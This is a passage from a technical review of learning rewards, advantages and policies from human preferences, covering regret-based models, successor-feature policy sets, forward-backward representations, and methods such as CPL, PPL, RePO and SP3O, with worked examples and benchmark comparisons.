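Another proposal is to refit the reward on random subsets of the policies, for example 20 times with half of the 70 policies each time. The stored successor features can be reused, so this requires only more fitting. If the resulting vans drive very differently from one another, the reward depends heavily on which policies were in the set. Some variation will come from the loss spikes, so one should also refit on the full set from different starting weights. Agreement between subsets is weaker evidence than disagreement, because if the full set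 lacks the short road, every subset lacks it too.

Finally, one can test the learned reward on preferences that weren't used to fit it. Knox and colleagues used held-out preferences for a different purpose, to compare preference models, and recommend them for detecting overfitting when there are many features. A high loss on held-out preferences could be due to noise, the wrong preference model, missing features or missing policies, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

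Computing that loss with both estimated and exact values, under the same learned weights, would help to isolate the effect of the policy set. For the junction pair, a plain weight of +0.5 gives a loss of 0.58 with the estimates and 0.69 with exact values, so the apparent success comes entirely from errors in the estimates. Held-out answers about the same kinds of clips cannot reveal mistakes about behaviour that no clip contains.

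## Choosing better policies, or replacing the set with a learned family

Many errors in estimated regret arise because a necessary policy is missing from the set. Knox and colleagues call the choice of policies an open question for every method that uses successor features. Their intuition is that the set should be diverse and include some policies that do reasonably well under the rewards the optimiser will try. They suggest four ways to find such policies but tested only the first, solving the task for random rewards.

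### Random rewards, grids and demonstrations

Random rewards are easy to draw, but using them to search for policies is wasteful. The search stops only after 300 draws in a row produce policies it has already found, so Knox and colleagues had to solve the delivery task at least 370 times to collect 70 policies. That takes little time on a grid of 100 cells, but it would take more than a year if each solution took a day.

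Another option is a regular grid of reward functions, which leaves no large region of weights unexplored. However, many grid points have the same best policy, because doubling every weight doesn't change which policy is best. The number of points also grows exponentially with the number of features. With three values per weight, six features give 729 reward functions to solve, and twenty features give about 3.5 billion.

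Policies can also come from imitation, in which an algorithm learns to copy recorded demonstrations. People demonstrate behaviour they want, so these policies should do well under rewards close to the true one. The successor features in the states the demonstrators visited can also be estimated from the recordings, by averaging the feature totals that followed. But regret also depends on the value of bad moves, which careful drivers rarely make. The set would also lack the policies that reveal that a reward function is wrong, such as one that hunts sheep efficiently, because nobody demonstrates them.

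### Adding policies during fitting

The fourth suggestion is to let the fitting process show which policies are missing. One version of the loop is:

1. Fit the weights with a small starting set.
2. Solve the task under the fitted weights.
3. If the new policy beats every stored policy in some state, compute its successor features and add it to the set.
4. Continue fitting from the current weights and return to step 2.
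5. Stop when step 2 finds no improvement.

When the loop stops, the estimated optimal values are exact under the final weights. If there are no ties for the best action, their slopes with respect to the weights are exact too, because the slope of V* is given by the best policy's successor features and the estimator now uses the same ones. The estimated and exact losses therefore have the same slope, so an algorithm that solved the task at every step could also have stopped there.

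A better solution might also exist elsewhere, since the loop can settle on the wrong weights, as in the junction example with endless driving. One precaution is to restart the fit from several sets of weights and keep all the policies found.

The loop could save much computation. If it finished in 20 rounds, a number chosen only for illustration, it would need 20 solutions instead of one for every pass over the data. For a task that takes a day to solve, fitting would take about three weeks instead of thirteen years. Unlike a store of random policies, the loop may need new solutions for each person, although it can keep the policies it found for earlier people.

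### A set that covers every reward

A finite set of policies can be good enough for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features, even though there are infinitely many such rewards. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) shows how to build such a set.

Suppose the junction also has a middle road, with three plain moves and one brick move. A plain move costs 1, a brick move costs b and a delivery earns 50. The short, middle and long roads are worth 49 − 2b, 47 − b and 44. If we plot value against b, each policy gives a straight line, and the highest line at each b gives the optimal value.

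The same is true with more weights, except that the lines become flat surfaces. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, and at least one of them is optimal for any given reward. A finite number of surfaces therefore makes up the whole optimal value function. Most policies are never the best for any weights, and one can leave them out. The successor features of those that remain form the convex coverage set:

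coverage set = all ψ^π for which some weights w give ψ^π · w ≥ ψ^π′ · w for every policy π′

Here ψ^π is an average over the possible starting states of an episode. For any weights, the set contains the successor features of a policy that is optimal for those weights.

Such a set would remove the value shortfall in the delivery task. Episodes there can start in any non-terminal cell. A policy with the highest average value over all these cells must achieve V* in each of them, because no policy can exceed V* in one cell to make up for a low value in another. The estimated regret would then be exact for every candidate reward, and the identifiability proof would apply again.

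The choice of starting states affects whether the regret estimates are correct. If every trip began at the same depot, a policy could be optimal from the depot and still drive badly on streets it never reaches from there. A clip that starts on one of those streets could then get the wrong regret, even with a complete coverage set.

### Finding the set with optimistic linear support

Optimistic linear support is an algorithm from research on agents with several objectives, and Alegre and colleagues adapted it to successor features. It repeatedly chooses the weights where a new policy could help most. In the following example, only the brick penalty b is unknown, and it lies between 0 and 10.

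The algorithm first solves the task at both extremes of b. The short road is best at b = 0, with a value of 49, and the long road is best at b = 10, with a value of 44. Their value lines cross at b = 2.5, where both roads have a value of 44.

A new policy could raise the value at the crossing by at most 3.75. The optimal value is a maximum of straight lines, so it is a convex function, and between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. At b = 2.5, the line from 49 to 44 has a height of 47.75, which is 3.75 above the current value. The word "optimistic" in the algorithm's name refers to this upper bound. When there are several crossings, the algorithm starts with the one where the possible gain is largest.

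Solving the task at b = 2.5 gives the middle road, which is worth 44.5. Its line crosses the other two at b = 2 and b = 3. The algorithm solves the task at both points, finds nothing better and stops. Solving the task five times is enough to find the best policy for every penalty from 0 to 10, because between neighbouring crossings the best stored value is a straight line that is exact at both ends, and the optimal value can't rise above that line.

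With six weights, the crossings become corners where several surfaces meet. The number of corners can grow steeply with the number of features, and each may require another full solution. You can stop early once the largest possible gain is small, and that gain limits the remaining shortfall, averaged over the starting states. This limit is much more informative than the general bound, which allowed a loss of 2,000 at the junction.

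Alegre and colleagues consider only weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. They say this loses no generality, because rescaling the rewards doesn't change the optimal policies. But rescaling by a positive number can't turn a penalty into a reward, and the delivery task requires both penalties and rewards. Adding a negated copy of each feature solves this, but increases the number of features from six to twelve.

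The method outperformed competing ways of reusing policies on discrete and continuous tasks. In these tests the agent knew each new reward function instead of inferring it from preferences. Covering every possible reward may also be more than preference learning needs, since the optimiser visits only some of the weights. Adding policies during fitting concentrates the computation on those weights but guarantees nothing about the rest.

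### Worst cases, caches and changed environments

In *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) also build a set one policy at a time. At each step, they find the reward under which the best policy in the set earns least, then add an optimal policy for that reward. They prove that each addition raises the worst-case return until no further policy can raise it.

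However, a low return does not necessarily mean a large shortfall from the best possible return. Suppose a delivery at the original three-road junction is worth either 50 or −50, with a brick penalty of 2. A set with policies for the long road and for leaving the map earns 44 in the first case and −1 in the second. No policy can earn more than −1 in the second case, so the worst-case return is already as high as possible and the algorithm stops, even though the set lacks the short road, which is worth 45 in the first case. This is the same set that reversed the predicted preference between the two roads, so a set can be optimal for the worst case and still give wrong estimates of regret.

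The bounds Nemecek and Parr use for their policy caches suit the estimator better. A preference-learning algorithm could skip the day-long solution in step 2 of the loop whenever such a bound shows that the set is already within, say, 0.1 of the optimum.

*Robust Successor Features*, from September 2026, deals with changes in how the environment responds to actions. Nikulski and colleagues describe each environment by two lists of weights, one for its rewards and one for its transition probabilities, and a network learns to combine them into a value. They trained the network on four of the 620 combinations of step cost and slipperiness in their grid test. Across all 620, it chose the best action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for a network that represented only the changes in reward. Their network received the true rewards and transition probabilities during the test. The method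 could help if people judged clips of a van on dry roads and the van later had to drive on ice, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing policies for a single fixed environment.

| Way of choosing policies | Evidence with preferences | Evidence with known rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | yes, on small grids | not needed for the estimator |
| Regular grid of rewards | suggestion only | – |
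| Imitation of demonstrations | suggestion only | – |
| Best policy for the current learned reward | suggestion only | – |
| Optimistic linear support | no | yes |
| Worst-case reward | no | yes |
| Policy cache with bounds | no | yes |
| Robust successor features | no | yes |

### A network instead of a list

Apart from robust successor features, all these methods store policies one by one. Universal successor features, which the robust version extends, replace the list with a network that takes the weights w as an input. Its output ψ(s, a, w) estimates the successor features of the best policy for those weights, so that

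Q*(s, a) ≈ ψ(s, a, w) · w

For any given reward weights, the policy takes the action with the highest value. During training, many weights are sampled, and the network is fitted to the Bellman recursion for each. The trained network can then estimate values for weights that were not sampled. In a regret model, this would supply Q* directly, and V* would be the highest Q* in each state.

No policy can then be missing, but the network can describe a policy inaccurately. Di Ventura and colleagues measured this trade-off on a grid of 104 cells, almost the same size as the delivery task. With a fixed number of stored policies, the error from missing policies grew as they added reward features, because the same few policies had to cover more possible rewards. Universal successor features had no such error, but the successor features themselves were much less accurate because one model had to describe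 every policy. The two methods had similar total errors.

With exact successor features, a stored set of policies can only underestimate optimal values. Preference learning loses this useful property when a network replaces the set, because the network can also overestimate those values.

### Forward-backward representations

With universal successor features, someone still has to choose the reward features. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn suitable features from recorded behaviour without reward labels. They also produce a continuous family of policies, each with its own vector z of perhaps 50 or 100 numbers.

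The method starts from visits to states. Let m(s, a, s⁺) be the expected discounted number of future visits to s⁺ after action a in state s, divided by how common s⁺ is in the recordings. A full table of these numbers would be enormous, so the method approximates it with two networks:

m(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺), when the agent follows policy π_z

The forward network F describes where the agent will go, and the backward network B describes the states it may reach. Each gives a vector of the same length as z. For a reward function r that depends only on the state, the method computes

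z = the average of r(s)B(s) over the recordings

The value formula follows in two steps. The value of an action is the number of visits to each state times the reward there, summed over states. Because of how m is scaled, this is an average over the recordings:

Q(s, a) = the average of m(s, a, s⁺)r(s⁺)

= F(s, a, z) · (the average of B(s⁺)r(s⁺)) = F(s, a, z) · z

The policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If the factorisation is exact, this product is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π_z. In that case π_z already takes the action with the highest value, so no change of action can improve it, and it is therefore optimal for r.

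On a small grid, the vectors could have one entry per cell. Apart from rescaling, z would then list the reward of each cell, F would list the expected visits to each cell, and their product would be the usual sum of rewards. The method becomes useful when much shorter vectors capture most of the same information.

### Finding the vector from preferences

The formula for z requires rewards, but people who compare clips don't provide any. One option is to fit a reward model to the comparisons and use its output. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* instead proposes FB-PbRL, which searches for z directly.

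The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of B. Training pushes these entries to be uncorrelated and of equal size across the recordings, and under that condition the reward weights equal z. The same vector then specifies both what the person wants and which policy to follow. Let B(σ) be the average of B over the steps of a segment. The preference model is

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[z · B(σ₁) − z · B(σ₂)]))

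For example, suppose the vectors have two entries and the two segments have averages of (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5). With z = (1, 0), the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so the model gives the first segment a probability of 0.65. If a person prefers that segment, the search moves z towards its average and away from the other segment's average. At z = (1, −1), the probability rises to 0.73.

With B fixed, this is logistic regression with 50 or 100 unknowns, so the loss is convex in z and has no poor local minima. The experiments, however, fix the length of z, which restricts the search to a sphere, which is not a convex set. They also score a segment by the cosine of the angle between z and B(σ), which ignores the length of B(σ).

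The score is a form of partial return divided by the segment's length, so FB-PbRL doesn't test the regret estimator. The forward network could supply the optimal advantages for a regret model, as F(s, a, z) · z minus the highest such value for any action in the same state. But F depends on z in a complicated way, and the loss would no longer be convex.

The search can also lead to a z unlike any used in training, where F may be inaccurate. To address this, a fine-tuning stage alternates between two updates. One uses the recordings to make F and B more accurate for the current z. The other uses the preferences to adjust z and B together, so that the embeddings B gives to preferred segments point in the direction of z. The policy changes along with them. Fine-tuning therefore specializes the networks for one task, while the initial training was meant to cover many.

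### What FB-PbRL achieved

The main tests in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* used 16 simulated tasks with a maximum score of about 1,000. The tasks involve a two-legged cheetah, a walker, a four-legged robot and a point that moves through a maze. For each of these four domains, the networks trained on five million recorded steps from an exploring agent. A program then labelled 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments by comparing their true total rewards.

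| Domain | Best earlier method | Search for z only | Search and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Maze | 337 | 69 | 571 |

Each number is an average over four tasks. The paper lists 345 for the search alone on Cheetah, but the four task scores average 424. The full method had the best score on 15 of the 16 tasks and exceeded 900 on seven. Fine-tuning was essential in the maze, where the search alone did worse than three of the five earlier methods.

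A second test compared FB-PbRL with methods that received true rewards for 10,000 recorded steps. FB-PbRL received 2,000 preferences between segments cut from 10,000 steps. It had the highest average for the cheetah and the four-legged robot, but not for the walker or the maze. FB-PbRL had one advantage, because it could fine-tune its networks for each task and the other methods could not. The test still shows that preferences can specify a task about as well as numerical rewards do.

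The method often worked with far fewer labels. On the four-legged robot, reducing the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%, and the method still outperformed its rivals when 20% of the labels were corrupted. But the program's labels followed total reward, as the model assumes, so these tests don't show what would happen if the labels followed regret.

The tests with human labels are harder to interpret. When the task was to turn a pen with a robotic hand, FB-PbRL scored 70 and the best rival scored 76. On a second version of the task, FB-PbRL scored 89 and the rival scored 75. When the task was to press a button, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time, against 70% for the best rival. But the human labels for the two pen tasks contradicted the true rewards in 60% and 55% of cases. An algorithm that relied on such labels would tend to learn the opposite of the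 task, so the good scores probably come more from the recorded behaviour, which FB-PbRL also learned to copy.

The researchers treat these contradictions as noise. Some may be, but a person who judges by regret will also disagree with the total reward whenever a clip earns little but ends in a promising position. Comparing the labels with exact regret would help distinguish noise from judgments based on regret.

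### Is it better than fitting a reward model first?

The researchers also tried the more obvious method of fitting a neural reward model to the preferences and computing z from its predictions. On two walker tasks, the predicted rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and the resulting policies did much worse than those based on true rewards.

Fine-tuning with a reward model worked better but still scored lower than FB-PbRL. It averaged 537 on the cheetah tasks, compared with 622 for FB-PbRL, and 714 on the four-legged robot, compared with 847. For the walker, it averaged 601, while the paper gives both 763 and 795 for FB-PbRL. The reward-model version also had twice as many fine-tuning steps, so its lower scores weren't due to a lack of training.

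FB-PbRL in effect fits a small linear reward model, although *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* describes it as doing without a reward model. In the paper's equations, each z corresponds to exactly one set of reward weights, so finding z also finds those weights. The experiment compares a linear reward with at most 100 adjustable parameters, built on features from five million steps, with a neural network that has to learn its features from 2,000 labels, so it is not surprising that the linear reward generalises better. The result is a reason to learn features from unlabelled behaviour, which a regret-based method could also do.

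Other choices mattered less. Replacing the logistic loss with one that pushes preferred and rejected segments a fixed distance apart lowered the averages by 6% to 11% in the three domains tested. Segments of 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps all gave averages between 763 and 809 on the walker.

FB-PbRL's full training takes longer than two of the earlier methods. For four walker tasks, its initial training took 18.5 hours and its fine-tuning 50 hours, compared with 44 hours for each of those methods. Spreading the initial training over more tasks would not close the gap, because fine-tuning alone takes 12.5 hours per task and the earlier methods take 11. However, FB-PbRL overtook the strongest competing method after about an hour of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could be stopped much sooner.

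### Where a learned family still fails

A vector of 50 or 100 numbers can't describe every reward function in a large task. The researchers checked how well weighted sums of B could reproduce the true rewards, and found mean squared errors between 0.0004 and 0.058. Rewards in these tasks range from 0 to 1, so at the largest error a typical prediction is off by about 0.24, although the researchers call these errors extremely low.

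Longer vectors reduce this problem. In the grid test by Di Ventura and colleagues, they made the factorisation more accurate but increased the error in the learned networks. Forward-backward training also may not learn the best features. Ollivier derived the best features for successor-feature methods whose policies stay close to a reference policy, and those from forward-backward training are close to them but generally not the same.

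Gaps in the recordings are more serious. The exploring agent in the maze started at the top left and seldom reached the bottom right. FB-PbRL scored 927 when the goal was at the top left and 6 when it was at the bottom right. Yet the bottom-right task had the smallest error in the check on rewards, 0.0004. This is probably because almost every recorded state had a reward of zero, so a model that always predicted zero would have looked nearly perfect.

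The preference comparisons also need to cover the vector space. If the compared segments hardly differ in some direction, their labels contain little information about that part of z. The theoretical guarantee for FB-PbRL is then weaker, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not help.

Small or poor datasets also lead the networks to overestimate values. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found that the values a forward-backward method predicted in a maze rose as the recordings became fewer or less varied, although the resulting policies performed badly. The network has to estimate the values of unrecorded actions, and taking the maximum again favours overestimates. When Jeen removed every move to the left from the recordings, the standard method reached neither of two goals, while a conservative version that lowers the values of unrecorded actions reached both.

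Overestimates would also distort regret. Suppose the best move in a state is worth 45 and the network wrongly values an unrecorded move at 60. The best move then appears to have a regret of 15, and the fitting process will change the reward to explain why people like it. The conservative correction would remove that error, but it could also bring back the value shortfall by making V* too low in states where the best move is missing from the recordings.

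## Learning advantages or policies directly

The loss uses optimal values only to calculate optimal advantages, so an algorithm can fit the advantages directly, without learning rewards or values and without needing a set of policies. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied this approach in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* and argued that many developers had been using it by accident.

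### Fitting the advantage

The algorithm learns an unconstrained function g(s, a), such as a neural network or a table with one number for each action in each state. It scores each segment by summing g over the segment's moves, and fits g to people's choices with the usual logistic formula and cross-entropy loss. If people judge by regret, g approaches the optimal advantage, up to a constant, as the number of choices grows without limit. The agent then takes the action with the highest g in each state.

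On the five-cell street, the table has six numbers. A perfect fit gives 0 for driving right from cell 2 and −2 for driving left, so the van drives right without an estimate of what a delivery is worth.

Learning advantages or policies directly takes more data. A table for the delivery grid has up to 400 numbers, while the reward function has six weights. In one experiment, Knox and colleagues used 100,000 computer-generated preferences per grid to fit such tables. With the fixed set of policies, a few hundred preferences were enough on most grids, although nobody has compared the two methods directly.

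### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

A developer who assumes people judge by partial return would minimise the same loss but call the fitted function a reward. If people actually judge by regret, that developer learns an advantage function and then trains an agent to maximise total advantage.

With exact advantages, this does no harm. Knox and colleagues prove that if the highest reward in every state is zero, the optimal policies are those that always take an action with a reward of zero. No reward is positive, so no policy can have a value above zero. Every state offers some action with a reward of zero, so a policy that always picks one has a value of exactly zero. V* is therefore zero everywhere, and

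Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × 0 = r(s, a)

In every state, the highest optimal advantage is zero by definition. When optimal advantages are used as rewards, the best action is therefore the one with the highest immediate reward, whatever the discount factor, and the optimal policies stay the same.

Using advantages as rewards also speeds up learning. Under the true reward, a van in cell 1 gets −1 for driving right and has to discover that a delivery follows two moves later. With advantages as rewards, it gets 0 for driving right and −98 for driving left, so trying each once is enough to find the better action. On 100 random grids, Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values by trial and error, learned faster from fitted advantages than from the true reward, and faster still from exact advantages (p < 0.00003 for both). The test favoured the advantages somewhat, because the researchers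 had tuned Q-learning on fitted advantage functions and started every value estimate at 0, which is already correct for the best action when the advantages are exact. An agent that has the advantages doesn't need Q-learning anyway, since it can look up the best action.

Fitted advantages are rarely exactly zero for the best action. When all segments have the same length, adding a constant to g leaves every prediction unchanged, just as it does with partial return. The constant doesn't affect an agent that takes the action with the highest g, but it may change the behavior of an agent that treats g as a reward. Suppose the fit adds 1.5 to every advantage on the street. Driving right from cell 2 gives 1.5, and driving back from cell 3 gives −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. Each round trip earns 1, so the van shuttles between the two cells forever. If the fit had added only 0.5, a round trip would lose 1 and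 the van would make the delivery.

Knox and colleagues call a segment that starts and ends in the same state a loop. In a task without randomness or discounting, an agent that treats g as a reward never ends the episode if g sums to a positive number over some loop, and always ends it if g sums to a negative number over every loop. This bias is harmless or even helpful when it suits the task. They predicted that the bias would determine which use of g worked better, and tested this in 1,080 runs that combined 90 small grids with 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, segments of one or two moves, and labels with or without noise. The two uses of g performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal.

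This support is weaker than it appears, because the researchers formed the hypothesis by studying 90 small grids, apparently the same ones. None of the grids had more than ten cells, so the small number of differences is also weak evidence about larger tasks.

Segments that continue with empty moves after the episode ends reduce the bias. Three best moves have zero regret, and so does one best move followed by two empty ones, so people who judge by regret have no preference between the two segments. To fit such ties, g must give the best moves a value of zero, the same as empty moves. On 30 grids, adding these segments brought the highest g in each state much closer to zero, though not all the way. Without them, agents that treated g as a reward performed poorly.

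One could instead subtract by hand the highest g value in each state from every g value in that state. Knox and colleagues advise against this because, if the labels follow partial return, g is a reward function and the subtraction can change which policies are optimal.

### Language models as advantage learners

Knox and colleagues use this result to reinterpret how developers fine-tune chatbots. The state is the conversation so far, and an action is a whole response. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. They then train the chatbot to give high-scoring responses, as if the conversation ended after each one. That amounts to setting γ to zero, which is odd for a system that holds long conversations.

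If people judge by regret, the fitted score is an optimal advantage, and choosing the response with the highest advantage is correct for any discount factor γ. This interpretation requires no change to the code. In the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) offered it as a hypothesis about why the usual method works so well.

Whether it is true depends on what annotators have in mind. Both responses follow the same prompt, so V* cancels and the comparison depends only on Q*, which accounts for everything that could follow the response. Suppose a user asks about a vague error message. One response guesses at a fix and the other asks which program the user was running. An annotator who thinks about the rest of the conversation may prefer the question, while one who judges each response as if the conversation ended there may prefer the guess. Knox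 and colleagues did not test which kind of judgment is more common.

The interpretation would affect the algorithm if people compared sequences of several responses. Knox points out that with γ = 0, the partial-return model would count only the first response in each sequence, while the regret model would count all of them.

### Writing the advantage as a policy

A g fitted without constraints is often not the optimal advantage of any reward function, because its highest value in each state need not be zero. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by fitting a policy instead.

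Their method, CPL, relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus for taking action a is −α log π(a | s), where α is a positive number that sets its size. In a state where the actions have values Q(a), the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise

the sum over actions of π(a) × [Q(a) − α log π(a)]

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This requires Q(a) − α log π(a) to be the same for every action. The sum is an average of this common value, so the common value is V*, the value of the state. Rearranging gives

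A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = α log π*(a | s)

With α = 1, an action that the optimal policy takes with probability 0.88 has an advantage of about −0.13, and an action it takes with probability 0.12 has an advantage of about −2.1. Even the best action now has a slightly negative advantage, because the agent sometimes takes other actions.

Replacing the advantages in the regret model with these log-probabilities gives CPL's preference model, which puts the following score into the usual logistic formula:

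score(σ) = α × the sum over the segment of γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Training adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the observed choices. Suppose α and γ are both 1 and each clip contains two moves. The policy gives the moves in the first clip probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the moves in the second clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.72 and 0.20, so the model gives the first clip a probability of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.20), or about 0.78, of being preferred.

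Every policy that training can reach corresponds to a valid advantage function. If the reward is α log π, a different policy π′ earns on average α log π − α log π′ at each step, including its entropy bonus. This equals −α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π′ from π, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so π is the optimal policy for this reward. The constant-shift problem also disappears, because adding a constant to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from adding up to 1.

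Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it gets unlimited answers from people who judge by this form of regret. With limited answers, many policies fit equally well, including some that put most of their probability on actions that no clip contains. To discourage such policies, the researchers multiply the rejected clip's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. Suppose one policy gives the preferred and rejected clips scores of −2 and −3, and another gives them −12 and −13. Both policies have the same loss because both differences are 1. With λ = 0.5, the differences become −0.5 and −5.5 and the losses become 0.97 and 5.50, so training favours the policy that stays closer to the recorded actions.

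In 2023, Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning (CPL) on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. A program labelled the comparisons by estimating the regret of 64-step clips. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward function and then runs reinforcement learning on recorded data, whereas CPL learns a policy directly from the comparisons. When the algorithms received the robot's state directly and had few comparisons, CPL did best on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it beat P-IQL on four tasks when comparisons were plentiful and roughly matched it when they were scarce. CPL trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for P-IQL.

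Results with human labels were mixed. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot (109 to 89) but lower on one set of recordings of a walker (48 to 72). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker labels did not follow regret, because they came from one person who applied a rule planned in advance.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to fine-tune language models without a separate reward model, is the special case of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) in which each segment is a single response and both responses follow the same prompt. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL to learn safe behaviour from recorded data.

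### Recording which policy produced a clip

The optimal advantage of an action assumes perfect behaviour afterwards. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that this leads to mistakes when the clips come from policies of varying quality. A bad outcome may be due to bad luck or to a policy that went on to act badly, and an algorithm that assumes perfect behaviour can only blame luck. Their method, PPL, labels each segment with the behaviour policy π that produced it and scores a move by

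Q^π(s, a) − V*(s)

Suppose the coin-tossing van drives right from cell 2. The optimal advantage of this move is 0. If we ignore the entropy bonus, PPL's score is 22 − 49 = −27, because the van will go back to tossing a coin. Cho and colleagues also call this score negated regret, but it includes future mistakes that Knox and colleagues' regret model leaves out.

The new score seems to require value estimates again, but the argument behind CPL removes them. Take α log π* as the reward. Following π* then has a value of zero from every state, while following π loses α times the KL divergence of π from π* at every step. The score is therefore

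α log π*(a | s) − α × the expected discounted sum of these divergences in later states

Cho and colleagues prove that every reward function with the same optimal policy gives the same score. Training replaces π* with the policy being learned. The first term is CPL's score. The second term pulls the learned policy towards the behaviour policies of preferred clips and away from those of rejected clips. Computing the second term exactly would require running each behaviour policy forward from every step, so they use the rest of the recorded clip as a single sample. If nobody knows which policy produced a clip, they assume one that always takes the recorded actions.

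They tested PPL on the same six robot-arm tasks. One dataset contained clips from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a mixed dataset also included clips from policies that succeeded 20% of the time. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks.

| Data | Comparisons | Imitating preferred clips | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies | every pair | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
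| Similar policies | one per segment | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed policies | every pair | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed policies | one per segment | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL had the best average every time, although P-IQL beat it in 10 of the 24 individual tests. CPL did worse than imitating the preferred clips, in contrast to its 2023 results. Noisier labels may partly explain this, since Cho and colleagues left out a step that Hejna and colleagues had used to make the estimated values more accurate.

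The results support PPL as a training method more than as a model of human judgment. A program labelled the clips using values from an expert policy, so the labels probably followed the optimal advantage, as CPL assumes. A person who watches a few seconds of good driving also might not mark it down for later mistakes. However, the policy labels seem useful. When the researchers replaced them with the assumption that each policy always takes the recorded actions, performance fell slightly on data from similar policies and much more on the mixed data.

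### The same score for text

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, from June 2026, adapts PPL to language models. Its premise is that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. The method, RePO, treats each step of an answer as an action. It replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, and scores a step by

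α × [log(π / π_ref) for this step + the average of log(π / μ) over the later steps]

Here π is the model in training and μ is the model that wrote the answer. DPO uses only the first term.

The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They compared RePO with DPO and KTO, which learns from answers individually labelled good or bad. The chat test, Arena-Hard, measures how often a judge model preferred the answers to a baseline's, and the mathematics tests measure the percentage of correct answers.

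| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

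RePO beat DPO in every row, but beat KTO in only two, by less than one point each time. On Minerva, a harder mathematics test, the larger model scored 22 with RePO and 27 with DPO. A simpler version of RePO doesn't use μ, which is useful because many datasets don't record the probabilities that the original model gave to its words. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 21.3 on MATH with this version, 19.5 with KTO and 13.5 with DPO.

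Another experiment tested whether RePO already favours complete solutions over incomplete ones. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (short pieces of text) from correct solutions and added 30,000 pairs in which the full solution was preferred. On GSM8K, this raised the smaller model's score with DPO from 72.6 to 77.7 but left its score with RePO almost unchanged. The size of DPO's gain is uncertain, because in the main results DPO scored 77.3 on the same test without the extra pairs. The labels in the mathematics experiments recorded only whether an answer was correct, so they do not show how people judge reasoning.

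### Judging the policy on the screen

*SP3O*, from August 2026, assumes that people extrapolate from the policy they are watching. For a segment of L moves from policy π, the score is

the discounted rewards before the last move + γ^(L−1) × (Q^π of the last move + an error)

This resembles the bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy, with the policy's own future used as the person's forecast. It includes neither an optimal value nor the value of the starting state. The paper's formula for the older regret model has the wrong sign, so it would favour the segment with more regret.

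SP3O doesn't need to estimate Q^π, because the evaluators' answers already reflect it. Suppose the coin-tossing van produces two one-move clips from cell 2. Driving right scores 22 and driving left scores −28, so evaluators strongly favour driving right, even if they don't know the optimal value is 49. The algorithm then makes driving right more likely, and the next clips come from a van with a better policy.

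In each round, the algorithm collects clips from the current policy and asks several times which clip in each pair is better. If 73% of the answers favour the first clip, inverting the logistic formula gives a score difference of about 1. The algorithm then makes the moves in the first clip more likely, by an amount that depends on this difference, and limits how far the policy can change before it collects new clips. The researchers prove that this changes the policy in the same direction as comparing whole episodes would, if the evaluators' forecasts are accurate and the clips come from the current policy.

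Short segments make the result depend heavily on the evaluators' forecasts, while long segments mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. If evaluators watch N steps in total and their forecasts are wrong by at most ν, the error in the policy's estimated value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√(L log(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) ν

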